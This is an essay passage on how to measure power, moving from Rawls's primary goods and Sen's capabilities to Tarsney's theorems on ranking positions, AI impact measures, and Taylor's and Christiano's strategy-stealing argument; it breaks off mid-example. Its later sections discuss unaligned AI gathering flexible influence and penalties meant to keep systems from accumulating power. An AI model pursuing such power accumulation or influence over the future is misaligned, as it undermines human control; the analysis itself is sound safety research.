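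The communal farmer can't bring back the common land by giving up wealth she doesn't want. She could give away 2 units and be left with 8, but her neighbours would still have their separate plots. The parties are choosing institutions for everybody, and a single citizen can't refuse those the way she can refuse wealth.

The reply works better for austere plans. Unlike the farmer, a monk who gives away his surplus may be as well off as he would have been without it. He still gains less than the trader from a rise in everyone's income, so equal increases in primary goods don't bring equal increases in ability. The critics' complaint that wealth is biased against "communal and austere" lives is therefore stronger for communal lives than for austere ones.

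*Behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Kis 2002) argues that the bias is fatal to Rawls's contract. The veil makes the parties interchangeable, so one of them, picked at random, can choose for everyone. This is legitimate only if primary goods are neutral between the preferences that the veil conceals. Otherwise that person would be choosing on behalf of the traders and not the farmers. Kis claims that the goods can't be neutral, and blames the idea of a contract by consensus rather than the details of Rawls's list.

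Piper points out that these early objections all assume the parties in the original position are real people who will later live in the society they have chosen and can regret the choice. A defender of Rawls could instead treat the original position purely as a device for reasoning. That might help with the complaint about violated convictions, but it wouldn't help with the comparison of citizens' shares. The trader and the farmer would still have equal incomes and unequal chances of living as they wish, even if nobody had ever stood behind a veil of ignorance.

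Rawls accepts that his institutions will suit some plans better than others. He says that it is neither possible nor desirable to let everyone advance their final ends, whatever they are, since some people want to oppress others. He thinks it is enough for the institutions to leave room for a wide range of worthwhile lives. His principles treat all permissible conceptions of the good as equally worthy only in the sense that society doesn't evaluate them. In later work he distinguished neutrality of aim from neutrality of effect, and gave up neutrality of effect as impracticable.

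This is hard to object to when the disappointed citizen wanted to dominate his neighbours. The communal farmer is a more difficult case, because her plan wrongs nobody, and she loses only because the parties' measure counted her neighbours' extra income and left out the common land. Rawls could correctly reply that any choice between the two arrangements will disappoint someone, but that doesn't show that income was the right basis for choosing.

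An index of primary goods is not neutral in scoring, and Rawls never meant it to be. He writes that the index determines what individuals can fairly claim from one another and doesn't try to estimate how far they succeed in advancing their ends.

### Who pays for expensive tastes

Rawls's other reply is that citizens are responsible for their ends. He considers two people with equal incomes, one satisfied with milk, bread and beans, and the other distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. The first will be happier, but an index of primary goods gives them the same score, which some economists regarded as a defect.

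Suppose the two have $50 a day to share, and the first needs $5 to be content while the second needs $45. To make them equally satisfied, we would give them those amounts. Compared with an equal split of $25 each, the bean eater would be paying $20 a day for the other's dinners. Rawls thinks this is unfair because people with modest tastes have presumably adjusted them to what they could expect to afford, and they shouldn't have less in order to spare others the results of poor foresight or self-discipline.

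Some of Rawls's critics agree with him here. Dworkin (1981), in *What Is Equality?*, notes that people with equal incomes will almost certainly differ in life satisfaction, and vice versa, so anyone who favours equality has to say which kind matters. He argues against equality of welfare, partly because it would give extra resources to people who deliberately cultivated expensive tastes.

The argument assumes, as Rawls explicitly says, that people have some control over what they want. He says that treating an expensive taste as grounds for compensation means regarding citizens as passive carriers of desires, whereas his theory holds that they can revise their ends. He adds that people will be less willing to take responsibility unless the public accepts this view of the person, at least implicitly.

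Many ends are harder to revise than a taste for wine. A man who believes that God requires him to make a costly pilgrimage can't just switch to a belief that costs less to follow. Rawls's principles still give him no claim to extra money, because they disregard the strength of convictions as well as cravings. Rawls compares this to religious toleration, which gives no weight to how strongly one person objects to another's faith. The comparison explains why the pilgrim may not restrict his neighbours' liberty, but it is less clear why it should settle who pays for his journey. On that question, Rawls's reply depends heavily on the claim that the pilgrim could have adjusted his plans.

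### The same goods, different abilities

People can also get less from the same goods for reasons unrelated to their ends. In *Equality of What?* (1979), Sen argued that Rawls's index ignores these differences. His main example is a disabled person who gets half as much utility as someone else from any given income. "Utility" here means happiness or the satisfaction of desires, as in traditional utilitarianism.

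Suppose Joe and Maya have 100 units of money to share. Joe gets utility of $2\sqrt{m}$ from $m$ units, while Maya, who can't walk, gets $\sqrt{m}$. For both, each extra unit adds less utility than the one before.

| Rule for sharing | Joe's money | Maya's money | Joe's utility | Maya's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total utility | 80 | 20 | 17.9 | 4.5 |
| Difference principle | 50 | 50 | 14.1 | 7.1 |
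| Equal utility | 20 | 80 | 8.9 | 8.9 |

The utilitarian rule gives Joe more money because he converts it into utility more efficiently. Maya is then doubly worse off, since she gets less money and less utility from any given amount. The difference principle, in its simplest form, doesn't account for her disability and splits the money equally. Only the rule that equalises utility gives her more.

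But this rule would help Maya for the wrong reason. Sen asks what would happen if she had a jolly disposition or low expectations. Suppose her temperament adds 10 to her utility no matter how much money she has. The equal-utility rule would now give her only 36 units and Joe 64, since each would have a utility of 16. She would lose more than half of her money because she is cheerful, even though she still can't walk.

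Sen concludes that both approaches leave out what people can actually do. He calls these abilities "basic capabilities", and his examples include moving about, getting enough to eat, having clothes and shelter, and taking part in community life. Suppose Joe can take a bus for $2 a trip, while Maya needs an adapted taxi that costs $10. With $1,000 each for transport, Joe can make 500 trips and Maya 100. Maya would need $5,000 to make as many trips as Joe. This calculation doesn't depend on how either of them feels about travelling or what they want to do when they arrive.

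Disability is the clearest case, but Sen also lists differences in health, longevity, climate, location, working conditions, temperament and body size (larger people need more food and cloth). If people were all very similar, equal goods would bring roughly equal capabilities, and counting goods would do little harm. Because people differ, Sen accuses Rawls of a kind of "fetishism" for treating goods as advantage itself instead of looking at the relationship between goods and persons, which is the same mistake that Morriss calls the vehicle fallacy when it is made about power.

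Rawls had warned that hard cases can distract us by arousing pity and anxiety about people whose lives are distant from ours. Sen answers that hard cases exist, and that leaving them out for fear of making a mistake may guarantee the opposite mistake. This seems right, especially if we are trying to identify the least advantaged members of a society, because a theory with that aim should account for people like Maya.

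In 1982 Rawls conceded part of the argument. He set special health needs aside and assumed that all citizens have physical and psychological capacities within a normal range. He suggested that a legislature might decide how much to spend on ordinary medical needs once it knew how common illness and accidents were, and that one might then try to extend the solution to harder cases. If there was no solution even for ordinary needs, he wrote, the idea of primary goods might have to be abandoned. For special needs, he thought Sen's capabilities might prove an essential complement to the index of primary goods.

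This answers only some of Sen's cases. Climate and body size vary considerably even within the normal range, so citizens who meet Rawls's assumption will still convert income at different rates. Rawls could say that these differences are small enough to ignore when designing a society's institutions, and sometimes they will be. But he couldn't reuse his reply about expensive tastes, because Maya can't learn to take the stairs in the way the wine lover might learn to like beans.

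### One number for several goods

An index also needs a weight for each good. Giving the basic liberties priority settles some of the weights, but not those of offices, income and self-respect. Rawls says that citizens' highest-order interests determine the relative importance of the goods, and that the details can wait until we know more about a particular society. He doesn't offer a general index. He also accepts that choosing between a property-owning democracy and democratic socialism involves weighing these goods against each other. Income and wealth alone presumably can't settle that choice, and Schwartz's socialist would have a stake in how the goods are weighted.

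The difficulty appears with just two goods. Suppose a painter wants money for materials and has little interest in running anything. Each unit of income is worth 3 to her plan and each unit of office is worth 1. A community organiser has the opposite priorities. They compare two bundles:

| Bundle | Income | Office | Worth to the painter | Worth to the organiser | Index with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
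| A | 8 | 2 | 26 | 14 | 10 |
| B | 3 | 6 | 15 | 21 | 9 |

The painter is better off with A and the organiser with B. An index has to give each bundle the same score no matter who holds it. Whichever bundle scores higher, the index contradicts one of their rankings, and a tie contradicts both. So if two people rank even one pair of bundles in opposite orders, no common index can match everyone's own ranking.

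We could instead require only that a bundle with more of both goods has a higher score. Any choice of positive weights satisfies this requirement, but the ranking of A and B depends on which weights we choose. If income has weight $v$ and office has weight $1-v$, A scores higher when $v$ is above 4/9, and B scores higher when $v$ is below 4/9. The requirement gives us no reason to prefer values of $v$ on one side of 4/9 to those on the other.

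With these weights, the difference principle can also favour a policy that leaves everyone less able to live as they want. Suppose one policy gives the painter bundle A and the organiser bundle B. With equal weights, the lowest score is 9. A second policy gives the painter 3 units of income and 7 of office, and gives the organiser bundle A. Both people now score 10, so the second policy is better for the least advantaged according to the index. But the painter's bundle is worth 16 to her instead of 26, and the organiser's is worth 14 instead of 21.

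Changing the weights won't prevent this. The painter and the organiser trade off the goods at different rates, so any fixed weights will fail to match at least one person's rate. Suppose the painter's rate differs from the index's. We can then find two bundles that the painter and the index rank oppositely, and imagine two policies that each give the painter one of them. If the organiser has far more of everything under both policies, and slightly more under the one the painter prefers, the difference principle will choose the policy that both of them reject. The argument assumes only that the index adds up weighted amounts and that institutions could provide these bundles.

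Counting only income doesn't avoid the conflict either. According to Rawls, Allan Gibbard showed in 1979 that the difference principle in its simplest form is incompatible with the Pareto principle, which says that an arrangement is better than another if some people prefer it and nobody prefers the alternative. Suppose a reform would raise the lowest income from $20,000 to $22,000 but require such long hours that everyone would rather not have it. If only income counts, the reform is still an improvement for the least advantaged.

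Rawls doesn't consider this a serious problem, because the Pareto principle has only a subordinate place in his theory. He says an economist may see the index as a makeshift that a better theory could replace. But he regards it as a social practice that lets people with different ideals reach a workable agreement, not as an accurate measure of some psychological quantity. Citizens who have agreed on a standard for their claims may have reason to keep to it even when it sometimes gives results they would all like to change. The same defence wouldn't work for a measure of ability, because it would be wrong to report that people have become more powerful when they have all become less able to get what they want.

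Capabilities also need weights, because someone has to decide how much being able to move about matters compared with taking part in the life of the community. Sen admits that this index problem is serious and in many ways comparable to Rawls's. People may broadly agree that some combinations of capabilities are better than others, but established conventions have to settle the other comparisons, so the result will depend on the culture.

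### Which arguments apply to AI systems

Rawls used primary goods only for questions about a society's basic institutions. He said that whether they suited other comparisons was a separate question, and pointed out that doctors and teachers rightly judge people by different standards. Measuring an AI system's power is even further from his purpose. His constant $p$ describes citizens who have a sense of justice, can revise their ends and want to cooperate on fair terms over a whole life. An analyst can't assume any of this about an arbitrary agent. The theorem agent, for example, has the single goal of finding one proof, and may place no value on being able to change that goal.

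Without the ideal of citizenship, most of Rawls's list loses its justification. One could still defend including income and wealth because they are useful for many purposes, but the example of the hermit called that empirical claim into question. It needs the same kind of evidence as the claim that compute is useful for many purposes.

Rawls's reply about responsibility doesn't apply to AI systems either. If the wine lover is responsible for his tastes, the bean eater doesn't owe him any money, but holding him responsible doesn't make him any more able to enjoy his dinner. Similarly, compute does little for the village agent, whoever chose its goal. An analyst who wants to know how well placed the agent is can't leave out its goal just because someone else is responsible for it.

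The three agents' conversion rates differed only because of their goals. Sen's argument, which applies without any premise about justice, shows that rates can differ even when goals are the same. Maya and Joe convert money into trips at different rates even if they want to go to the same places. Likewise, if two agents both want digits of pi but one has software that needs five times as much compute per digit, 100 units of compute will give that agent 20 trillion digits and the other 100 trillion. Even for agents with identical final goals, a resource measure is reliable only if they are about equally good at using their resources.

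The index problem applies as soon as a measure combines compute with money or influence. Market prices help when a system can freely exchange one resource for another, since it can then sell what it doesn't need. They don't help much with permission to run code on a hospital's network, or with the trust of its staff, because the system usually can't buy or sell these. An analyst could report only the comparisons that hold for every goal instead of a single score, but Tarsney's work on incomplete rankings suggests that this may leave many pairs of agents unranked.

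Rawls's approach is more useful to regulators than to forecasters. When regulators cap the compute or permissions a system may hold, they need a standard that developers can check and that doesn't require anyone to know the system's goals. They can openly choose how much weight to give each resource for that purpose, as citizens might choose an index of primary goods, without claiming that two systems at the cap are equally powerful.

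## Why no complete ranking of power suits every goal

An index that combines several resources needs weights, and any weights will suit some goals better than others. A ranking based directly on what agents could bring about, rather than on their resources, also has to favour some goals unless it leaves some pairs of agents unranked.

Suppose we rank one position above another only if it is at least as good for every goal. This amounts to Tarsney's power as inclusion, which requires the higher position to offer every lottery that the lower one does. So when each of two positions offers a lottery the other doesn't, each is better for some goal, and no ranking that suits every goal can order them.

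Tarsney requires much less, only that an agent with a randomly generated utility function be at least as likely to choose the higher position as the lower one. A ranking can meet this condition even if it contradicts many individual goals, but he proves that no complete ranking can.

### Swapping the outcomes

An agent that can guarantee a sunny wedding seems as powerful as one that can guarantee a rainy wedding, although neither can do what the other can. Tarsney therefore tries a looser version of inclusion, in which we may swap the labels on outcomes before comparing the two sets. One position then has more power than another if it offers a relabelled copy of everything the other offers, plus something else. Turner and colleagues' theorems rely on the same kind of relabelling.

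According to his Proposition 3, an agent with a random goal is at least as likely to choose the position with more power in this sense as the one with less, but the two choices can be equally likely. In his example, an agent that goes up gets a lottery over three outcomes with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. If it goes down, it can choose between two lotteries over the same outcomes, one with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Going down gives it more power because swapping the first two outcomes turns the upper lottery into the first lower one, which leaves a spare. But the agent will go up if it prefers the first outcome to the second, and down if it prefers the second to the first. These preferences are equally likely, so the spare lottery doesn't make it more likely to go down.

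Proposition 4 gives a better guarantee for a stricter definition, in which the relabelled copy must lie in the interior of the larger set. Suppose an agent that goes east gets outcome $a$ with probability 80%, and $b$ and $c$ with 10% each. Going west swaps the probabilities of $a$ and $b$, but also lets the agent move up to 5 percentage points from any outcome to any other. All agents that prefer $b$ to $a$ will go west, and so will some that slightly prefer $a$. For example, an agent with utilities of 0.6, 0.58 and 0 for $a$, $b$ and $c$ expects 0.538 in the east and 0.554 in the west. More than half of all agents therefore go west, although an agent that cares only about $a$ still goes east.

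### Why easy and picky agents disagree

Both definitions still leave many pairs unranked, and Tarsney's Proposition 5 says that no definition can rank every pair without breaking his condition. His proof uses two options, which are easiest to follow with four possible outcomes:

- Option A lets the agent remove one outcome of its choice, which leaves the other three with a probability of 1/3 each.
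- Option B lets the agent raise one outcome of its choice to a probability of 1/2, which leaves the other three with 1/6 each.

An agent that dislikes one outcome and is fully satisfied with any other gets an expected utility of 1 from A, because it can rule out that outcome, and 5/6 from B. An agent that likes only one outcome gets 1/3 from A and 1/2 from B.

Suppose a complete ranking places A above B. We can then choose a distribution of goals in which 99% of agents like only one outcome, each outcome is equally likely to be the favourite, and the remaining 1% of the probability covers every other kind of goal. This distribution satisfies all of Tarsney's conditions on a random goal, yet at least 99% of agents will choose B. If the ranking places B above A, we can choose a distribution in which nearly all agents dislike only one outcome, and at least 99% will choose A. Ranking A and B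 equally also fails, because agents would have to be equally likely to choose either one under every distribution.

For other goals, we can order the agent's four utilities from worst to best as $u_1\le u_2\le u_3\le u_4$. The difference in expected utility is then

$$EU(A)-EU(B)=\frac{(u_2+u_3)-(u_1+u_4)}{6}.$$

The agent prefers A if its two middling outcomes are, on average, closer to the best than to the worst, and B if they are closer to the worst. In Tarsney's terms, an "easy to please" agent mainly wants to avoid a few bad outcomes, while a "hard to please" one wants to make a few good outcomes more likely. He adds that an agent that values most outcomes about equally, apart from a few outliers, wants selective control over those outliers, while one that finds about half of all outcomes good and half bad mainly wants to get one of the good outcomes.

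Averaging over goals hides this disagreement. If the four utilities are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, their expected values from worst to best are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Option A has an average value of $(0.4+0.6+0.8)/3=0.6$, and B has $0.8/2+(0.2+0.4+0.6)/6=0.6$. The scores are equal, but most agents strictly prefer one of the options.

Tarsney also considers a measure that appears not to depend on any goals. It is the average, over every event (every set of outcomes), of the highest probability the agent could give that event. With four outcomes there are 16 events, and A and B both score about 0.646. An agent can do better with A at ensuring that one of three outcomes happens and better with B at bringing about a single outcome, but these differences cancel because the measure gives every event equal weight. If single outcomes had more weight, B would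 score higher.

The disagreement remains when there are many outcomes. In the general version of the proof, B gives the chosen outcome three times the probability of each other outcome. With 100 outcomes, an agent with a single favourite has about a 1.0% chance of getting it under A and 2.9% under B. An agent that dislikes a single outcome is certain to succeed under A and has about a 99.0% chance under B.

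### Counting options

Economists and philosophers ran into a similar difficulty when they tried to measure freedom of choice. They wanted to say which of two sets of options gives a person more freedom, preferably without first deciding what the person ought to want. Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu (1990) proposed three axioms:

- All sets with only one option offer equal freedom, since none of them offers a choice.
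- Two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- Adding the same new option to two sets doesn't change which of them offers more freedom.

Under these axioms, a set's rank depends only on how many options it contains. By the first axiom, a train alone ranks equal to a bicycle alone. Adding a bus to both keeps them equal, so {train, bus} ranks equal to {bicycle, bus}. By repeating such steps, we can replace one option at a time to show that any two sets of the same size rank equally. The second and third axioms together imply that an extra option always raises a set's rank.

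Pattanaik and Xu themselves noticed that when freedom is measured by counting options, a red car adds as much freedom as any other option, even for somebody who already has a blue one. In Thorstad's Dreamland, many nearly identical sheep-counting states likewise inflate the count. *Power and freedom in mechanisms* (Basteck and Lojkine, 2025) partly avoids the problem by treating two outcomes as one if the person would be indifferent between them under every preference she might have. This seems sensible, but the analyst has to know which preferences are possible, and the red car counts separately again if even one possible person cares about the colour of cars.

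Sen objects to measuring freedom by counting options, because bad options shouldn't count as much as good ones. If a prisoner can choose among five unpleasant punishments and a free woman among four pleasant holidays, counting options would rank the prisoner as freer. *On compromising freedom of choice and subjective* (2025) argues that the value of choice can't be reduced to the size of a capability set, the set of things a person could be or do. Two such sets may both be infinite even though one is clearly better.

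Counting options is the right method for one particular distribution of goals. Basteck and Lojkine study rules that turn people's reported preferences into an outcome and under which nobody gains by lying. A person's menu is the set of outcomes she could get by changing her report. They prove that if she is equally likely to have any strict ordering of the outcomes, then for every k, a larger menu gives her at least as good a chance of getting one of her top k outcomes. With ten possible outcomes, a menu of three has a 30% chance of containing her favourite, and a menu of five has a 50% chance. The result doesn't hold for other distributions, such as one in which everyone needs medicine and nobody cares about wallpaper.

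The count also depends on other people's preferences. In a yes-or-no vote, a person's menu has two outcomes if her vote is decisive and one if it isn't, so its expected size is one plus the probability that her vote is decisive. As with the three shareholders, that probability depends on how the others are likely to vote.

David Kreps (1979) started from a person who has to choose a set of options now and will pick from it later. He gave conditions under which she ranks the sets as if she were adding up the value of her best option over the various tastes she might turn out to have:

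$$V(X)=\sum_s \max_{x\in X}u_s(x),$$

where $X$ is a set of options and $u_s$ is her utility function if she turns out to have taste $s$, with the importance of that taste already built in. For example, suppose a traveller has to book a restaurant for next week. There is a 60% chance that she will want fish and a 40% chance that she will want steak, and a meal is worth 1 to her if it is what she wants and 0.2 otherwise. A fish restaurant is worth 0.68 to her, a steakhouse 0.52, and a restaurant that serves both 1. Adding a dish that she would never choose adds nothing, however many such dishes there are, so this method deals with both Sen's objection and the red car.

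Kreps's formula works much like POWER and also depends on the distribution. If the chance of wanting fish were 40%, the steakhouse would be worth more than the fish restaurant. The traveller can consult her own expectations about what she will want, but an observer ranking unknown agents has nothing comparable. *Multi-objective stochastic linear programming with recourse and flexible decision making* (2024) applies the idea of flexibility more cautiously, ranking one set above another when, for every option in the lower set, the higher set has one at least as good. This doesn't require probabilities for future tastes, but it can't rank the fish restaurant against the steakhouse.

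Ian Carter defended a value-free measure in *A Measure of Freedom* (1999). He argued that freedom has value beyond the value of the specific things we are free to do, partly because we don't know which of them will matter. This is a good reason to care how many options people have, including options nobody currently wants. But it doesn't make a value-free measure neutral in scoring. Options A and B offer four choices each, so a count gives them the same score, although each is better for some goals. Carter could accept this, since he wanted to measure how free people are rather than how able they are to get what they want.

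### Measuring an AI system's impact

AI researchers have had a similar dispute about impact measures, which score how much an AI system's actions change the world. A designer can subtract the score from the system's reward so that a robot crossing a room goes around a vase instead of knocking it over. This appeals to designers because they don't have to list everything people care about. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind described one such measure, relative reachability. It compares the states a system could still reach after acting with those it could have reached by doing nothing. Breaking the vase puts every state with an intact vase out of reach, so the system receives a penalty.

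In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, Alexander Turner used goals instead of states. For each utility function $u$, his measure compares how well the agent could do after an action with how well it could do after waiting, and adds up the differences:

$$\sum_u w_u\,\big|V_u(\text{act})-V_u(\text{wait})\big|.$$

The absolute value penalises the agent for gaining ability as well as for losing it, which discourages it from accumulating power. It also prevents the cancelling that hid the difference between A and B. If an agent exchanges A for B, its average ability over uniform goals stays at 0.6. But its ability rises by 1/6 for each goal with one favourite outcome and falls by 1/6 for each goal with one disliked outcome, and Turner's measure counts both changes.

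The sum covers all computable utility functions, so Turner doesn't have to choose which goals to include, but he still has to choose the weights $w_u$. Because there are infinitely many of these functions, equal weights would add up to infinity, so some goals have to count for more than others.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, doubted that any impact measure could be free of human values, safe and useful at once. The first two are easy to achieve together. Suppose an agent's utility never exceeds 1, doing nothing gives it 0, and every other action incurs a penalty of 2. The agent will always do nothing, which makes it harmless but useless. To show why a more permissive measure needs values, Shah imagined that people cared enormously about being better than machines at board games. Building a program that beats the best Go players would then be a catastrophe, although it hardly changes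 anything physical. A measure that allows such programs in our world but forbids them in the imagined one must contain some information about what people value.

Turner replied that nobody had yet described a real catastrophe with a low objective impact. He also warned that it is hard to tell "it can't be done" from "I don't see how to do it", and thought that premature claims of impossibility had already held back work on impact measures. One answer was that a catastrophe might come gradually, as AI systems made the world change faster than people could follow, without any single step having an unusually large impact. Turner later gave up his own longer list of requirements and wrote that Shah's three were about right, without accepting that every measure must fail to meet them all.

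Krakovna told AXRP that she largely agreed with Shah. She mentioned Stuart Armstrong's example of a robot that knocks a bucket of water into a swimming pool. This doesn't matter unless the water is special in some way, and the robot can't tell which changes matter without knowing something about people's preferences. She suggested that designers could include such preferences in how the system describes states, in the weights on the options it can reach, or both. She wasn't sure this would be easier than teaching the system human values directly, but thought it might make the reward function easier to interpret.

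Shah acknowledged that he hadn't proved his claim. Tarsney proved Proposition 5, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because an impact measure doesn't have to rank every pair of positions. It only has to rule out catastrophes and leave the system able to do useful work, even if it also forbids many harmless actions. Whether such a measure exists depends on what actual catastrophes are like, and we can't learn that from a theorem about arbitrary goals.

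### Partial rankings, stated goals and ranges

One response is to accept a partial ranking, in which some options, such as A and B, can't be ranked against each other. Suppose option C lets the agent choose any two of the four outcomes and gives each a probability of 1/2. By randomizing over which pair it chooses, the agent can reproduce any lottery available under A or B. An agent with any goal therefore does at least as well with C, so we can rank C above both A and B without knowing anything about the agent.

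Even slight knowledge of an agent's goals can make a partial ranking more complete. Basteck and Lojkine show that if any outcome could be a person's favourite, one rule is always at least as good for her as another only if the menu it gives her always includes everything on the other rule's menu. But in one of their examples, the person is known to rank outcome $c$ last. A menu of $a$ and $b$ is then better for her than a menu containing only $c$, although neither menu includes the other. Similarly, an analyst who is sure that a system doesn't care about the colour of its server racks can ignore differences in that colour when comparing the system's options.

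Another response is to state a goal distribution and accept the complete ranking it produces. Basteck and Lojkine mention two economists, Rommeswinkel and Sher, who build measures of freedom from a probability distribution over preferences. This works well if the analyst knows something about where the goals come from. For example, a developer who has tested many systems trained in the same way may have good evidence about which goals are common among them. Tarsney concludes that a notion of power derived purely from first principles will either leave some situations unranked or fail to predict what agents choose.

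An analyst without such evidence can calculate the score for several distributions and report the range. In the table, the "mostly good" and "mostly bad" rows use independent utilities of $1-v^2$ and $v^2$, where $v$ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

| Goals | Option A | Option B | Option C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One disliked outcome | 1.000 | 0.833 | 1.000 |
| Outcomes mostly good | 0.778 | 0.756 | 0.867 |
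| Uniform | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.700 |
| Outcomes mostly bad | 0.422 | 0.444 | 0.533 |
| One liked outcome | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The table shows that C is never worse than A or B, that the order of A and B depends on the goals, and that the difference between A and B is small except in the extreme rows. The formula for A and B shows that no goal with utilities between 0 and 1 can separate them by more than 1/6. Reporting this range of results is more informative than reporting a tie at 0.6 or refusing to compare them. However, the range depends on which distributions the analyst chooses to include. Without the last two rows, A would have seemed at least as good as B.

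How to compare power depends on the purpose of the comparison. A regulator checking whether a new permission makes a system more powerful can often use a partial ranking, because the system usually keeps its old options. Comparing a person with an AI system is harder, because each can probably do things that the other can't. A range then describes their relative power more accurately than a single number, unless there is good evidence about the goals of each.

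### Near-absolute power

We can put absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, at the top of the ranking without choosing a goal distribution. An agent with absolute power can produce any lottery over outcomes by randomizing among its choices, so the set of lotteries available to it includes every other agent's set.

Agents can still differ in how much they would give up for absolute power. An agent that dislikes only one outcome already gets everything it wants from option A, so it has no reason to take any risk to gain absolute power. An agent with one favourite outcome has only a 1/3 chance of success with A, so it would accept up to a 2/3 risk of total failure for a chance of absolute power. With B, every outcome has a probability of at least 1/6 whatever the agent does, so any agent that prefers some outcomes to others would strictly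 prefer absolute power to B.

Suppose an agent has nearly absolute power and can give any one of the four outcomes a probability of 97%, with 1% for each of the others. The agent that dislikes one outcome gets 0.99, slightly less than it would get from A. But any agent with utilities between 0 and 1 gets at most 0.03 less than the best it could get from any position. A ranking that puts this position above every other may therefore contradict some goals, but never by more than 0.03. For positions in the middle, such as A and B, the disagreements can be much larger.

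Whether an agent has near-absolute power depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. Tarsney says absolute power may be impossible if we distinguish them finely enough. Suppose an AI system controls every building, road and bank account in a village, but can raise the chance that the villagers freely consent to a plan no higher than 32%. If the list of outcomes includes their consent, the system doesn't have near-absolute power in Tarsney's sense, though it would seem to if the list left consent out.

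## Whether equal resources give rival goals equal influence

People compare the resources of humans and AI systems partly to predict who will shape the future. If two rivals with different goals hold equal resources today, we might expect them to have equal influence in a hundred years. If that is right, neither goal gives its holder a competitive advantage, and counting resources is a good way to forecast influence, even though it is a poor way to measure ability. The main argument for this view is that if a rival finds a clever way to gain resources, an agent with the same resources can copy it.

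### Copying a rival's strategy

Jessica Taylor, an AI safety researcher, made the argument precise in *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games* (2017). In a unit-sum game, each of $n$ players chooses an action and receives a nonnegative share of a prize, and the shares always add up to 1. The shares depend on the players' actions and may also depend on a fact about the world that the players don't know. The game is symmetric if swapping two players' actions swaps their shares and leaves everyone else's unchanged.

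Suppose a coalition has at least a fraction $(k-1)/k$ of the players, where $k$ is a whole number greater than 1, and knows how its opponents choose their actions. Taylor proves that the coalition can then expect a share of at least $(k-1)/k$, whatever the unknown fact turns out to be.

Suppose humans control 98 of 100 players and an AI controls the other two. The humans divide into 49 pairs, and each pair chooses its actions the same way the AI's pair does. If the AI rolls a die to decide, each human pair rolls its own die. By symmetry, all 50 pairs expect the same share, so the AI gets 1/50 and the humans get 49/50. The humans don't need to be better coordinated than the AI, because each human has to coordinate only with their partner. Taylor thinks this matters because a small group can probably spy on a large one more easily than the reverse, so a plan that relied on a secret shared by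 all 98 might leak.

Minorities are not guaranteed influence in proportion to their size. Suppose each of 100 players names a whole number from 1 to 1,000, and those who named the most popular number split the prize. A coalition of 60 can secretly agree on a random number. Each of the other 40 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of naming that number, so together they expect less than a thousandth of the prize, although they are 40% of the players.

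A majority can also get less than a proportional share of the prize. A commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that a coalition of nearly two thirds of the players sometimes can't get more than half of the prize. In one such game, five players each choose red or blue. Everyone in the larger group pays a dollar, and the smaller group divides the money. If two allies choose different colours, the other three can do no better than split two and one. Three players then pay a dollar each and two receive $1.50 each, so the allies gain 50 cents overall and the other three lose 50 cents. Adding a dollar to each player's result and dividing by five turns this into a unit-sum game. The three players then have $(3-0.5)/5=50\%$ of the prize, although they are 60% of the players. Taylor's theorem guarantees them no more than this, because 1/2 is the largest fraction of the form $(k-1)/k$ that doesn't exceed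 60%.

The theorem doesn't mention the players' goals, but symmetry requires that their goals not affect what they receive. If the two agents had made the same offer to the sponsors who paid for records in pi but not in the square root of two, only one would have been paid. Their situation isn't symmetric, so the theorem doesn't apply.

Taylor raises a different problem, that a good way to gain resources in one place may not work in another. An agent beside a river can build a dam, but an agent in a desert gains nothing by copying it. She therefore suggests interpreting an action in the game as a method for choosing a plan based on one's circumstances. It isn't obvious how an agent could infer such a method by watching a rival build a dam.

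### Flexible influence

Christiano applied Taylor's result to the long-run future. Suppose humans control 99% of the world's resources, and unaligned AI, whose goals conflict with what humans want, controls 1%. The humans could divide into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If each group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, humans should end up with 99% of the influence. We might then hope that at least 99% of the universe's resources will go towards things humans like.

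This argument depends on the strategy-stealing assumption: for any strategy that an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that would let it "capture a similar amount of flexible influence over the future". The name comes from game theory, and "stealing" a strategy here just means copying it. Humans need flexible influence, which they can direct to different goals later, because they don't yet know what they want in the long run. An AI that wants paperclips can start turning steel into paperclips at once, while humans may prefer to keep the steel until they decide what to use it for.

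Christiano takes the assumption seriously mainly because most ways of gathering resources don't depend on what the resources are for. An aligned AI can do exactly what an unaligned one does, but put the money into a different bank account. He also thinks our decisions have little effect on what is possible in the distant future. Colonising space a few decades earlier hardly matters when astronomical events take far longer. If so, then unless we cause our own extinction, we mostly affect how much weight each set of preferences will have.

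Some strategies are harder to copy. If you prefer to work with people who share your values, I can do the same only if my values are as common as yours. A parliament with obscure rules might allow manoeuvres that favour one side and have no equivalent for the other. The losing side could try to set up a different parliament, but Christiano isn't sure this would always work. He admits there is no clean argument for the assumption, and treats it as a plausible default while looking for ways it could fail.

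### Eleven ways to fall behind

He found eleven. In a comment on Christiano's post, Lukas Finnveden sorted nine of them into three groups, some of which overlap.

In the first group, some goals make it intrinsically easier to gather flexible influence. Christiano's most important concern here is that people might learn to build very capable AI systems without learning to choose the systems' goals. If every such system wanted paperclips, building one would be an excellent strategy for someone who wanted paperclips but a terrible one for everyone else. Institutions could have a similar bias. A company that rewards its staff for sales may outgrow one that tries to reward kindness, because sales are easier to count. Christiano is less worried about this, because companies currently use most of their influence to pay wages and dividends to humans, and are bad at defending interests of their own.

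Simple goals may also make cooperation easier. A million agents that all want paperclips have less to argue about than a million people with different ideas of a good life. And as long as humans still make important decisions, having goals that are easy to defend helps.

The second group of failures arises because the world isn't a unit-sum game. Taylor's theorem assumes that the shares always add up to 1, which makes power fully rivalrous. But agents can destroy the prize or threaten to, and an agent with less to lose can make a more credible threat.

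Wei Dai later gave an example in which caring about what happens if a rival wins puts a player at a disadvantage. At most one of two players, A and B, can win. Each gets 3 for winning and 0 if nobody wins. If the other player wins, A gets 2 and B gets 0. A moves first, and can surrender, pass, or press a button that makes whoever presses it the winner with probability 60% and otherwise leaves no winner. If A passes, B has the same options. If both pass, each wins with probability 50%.

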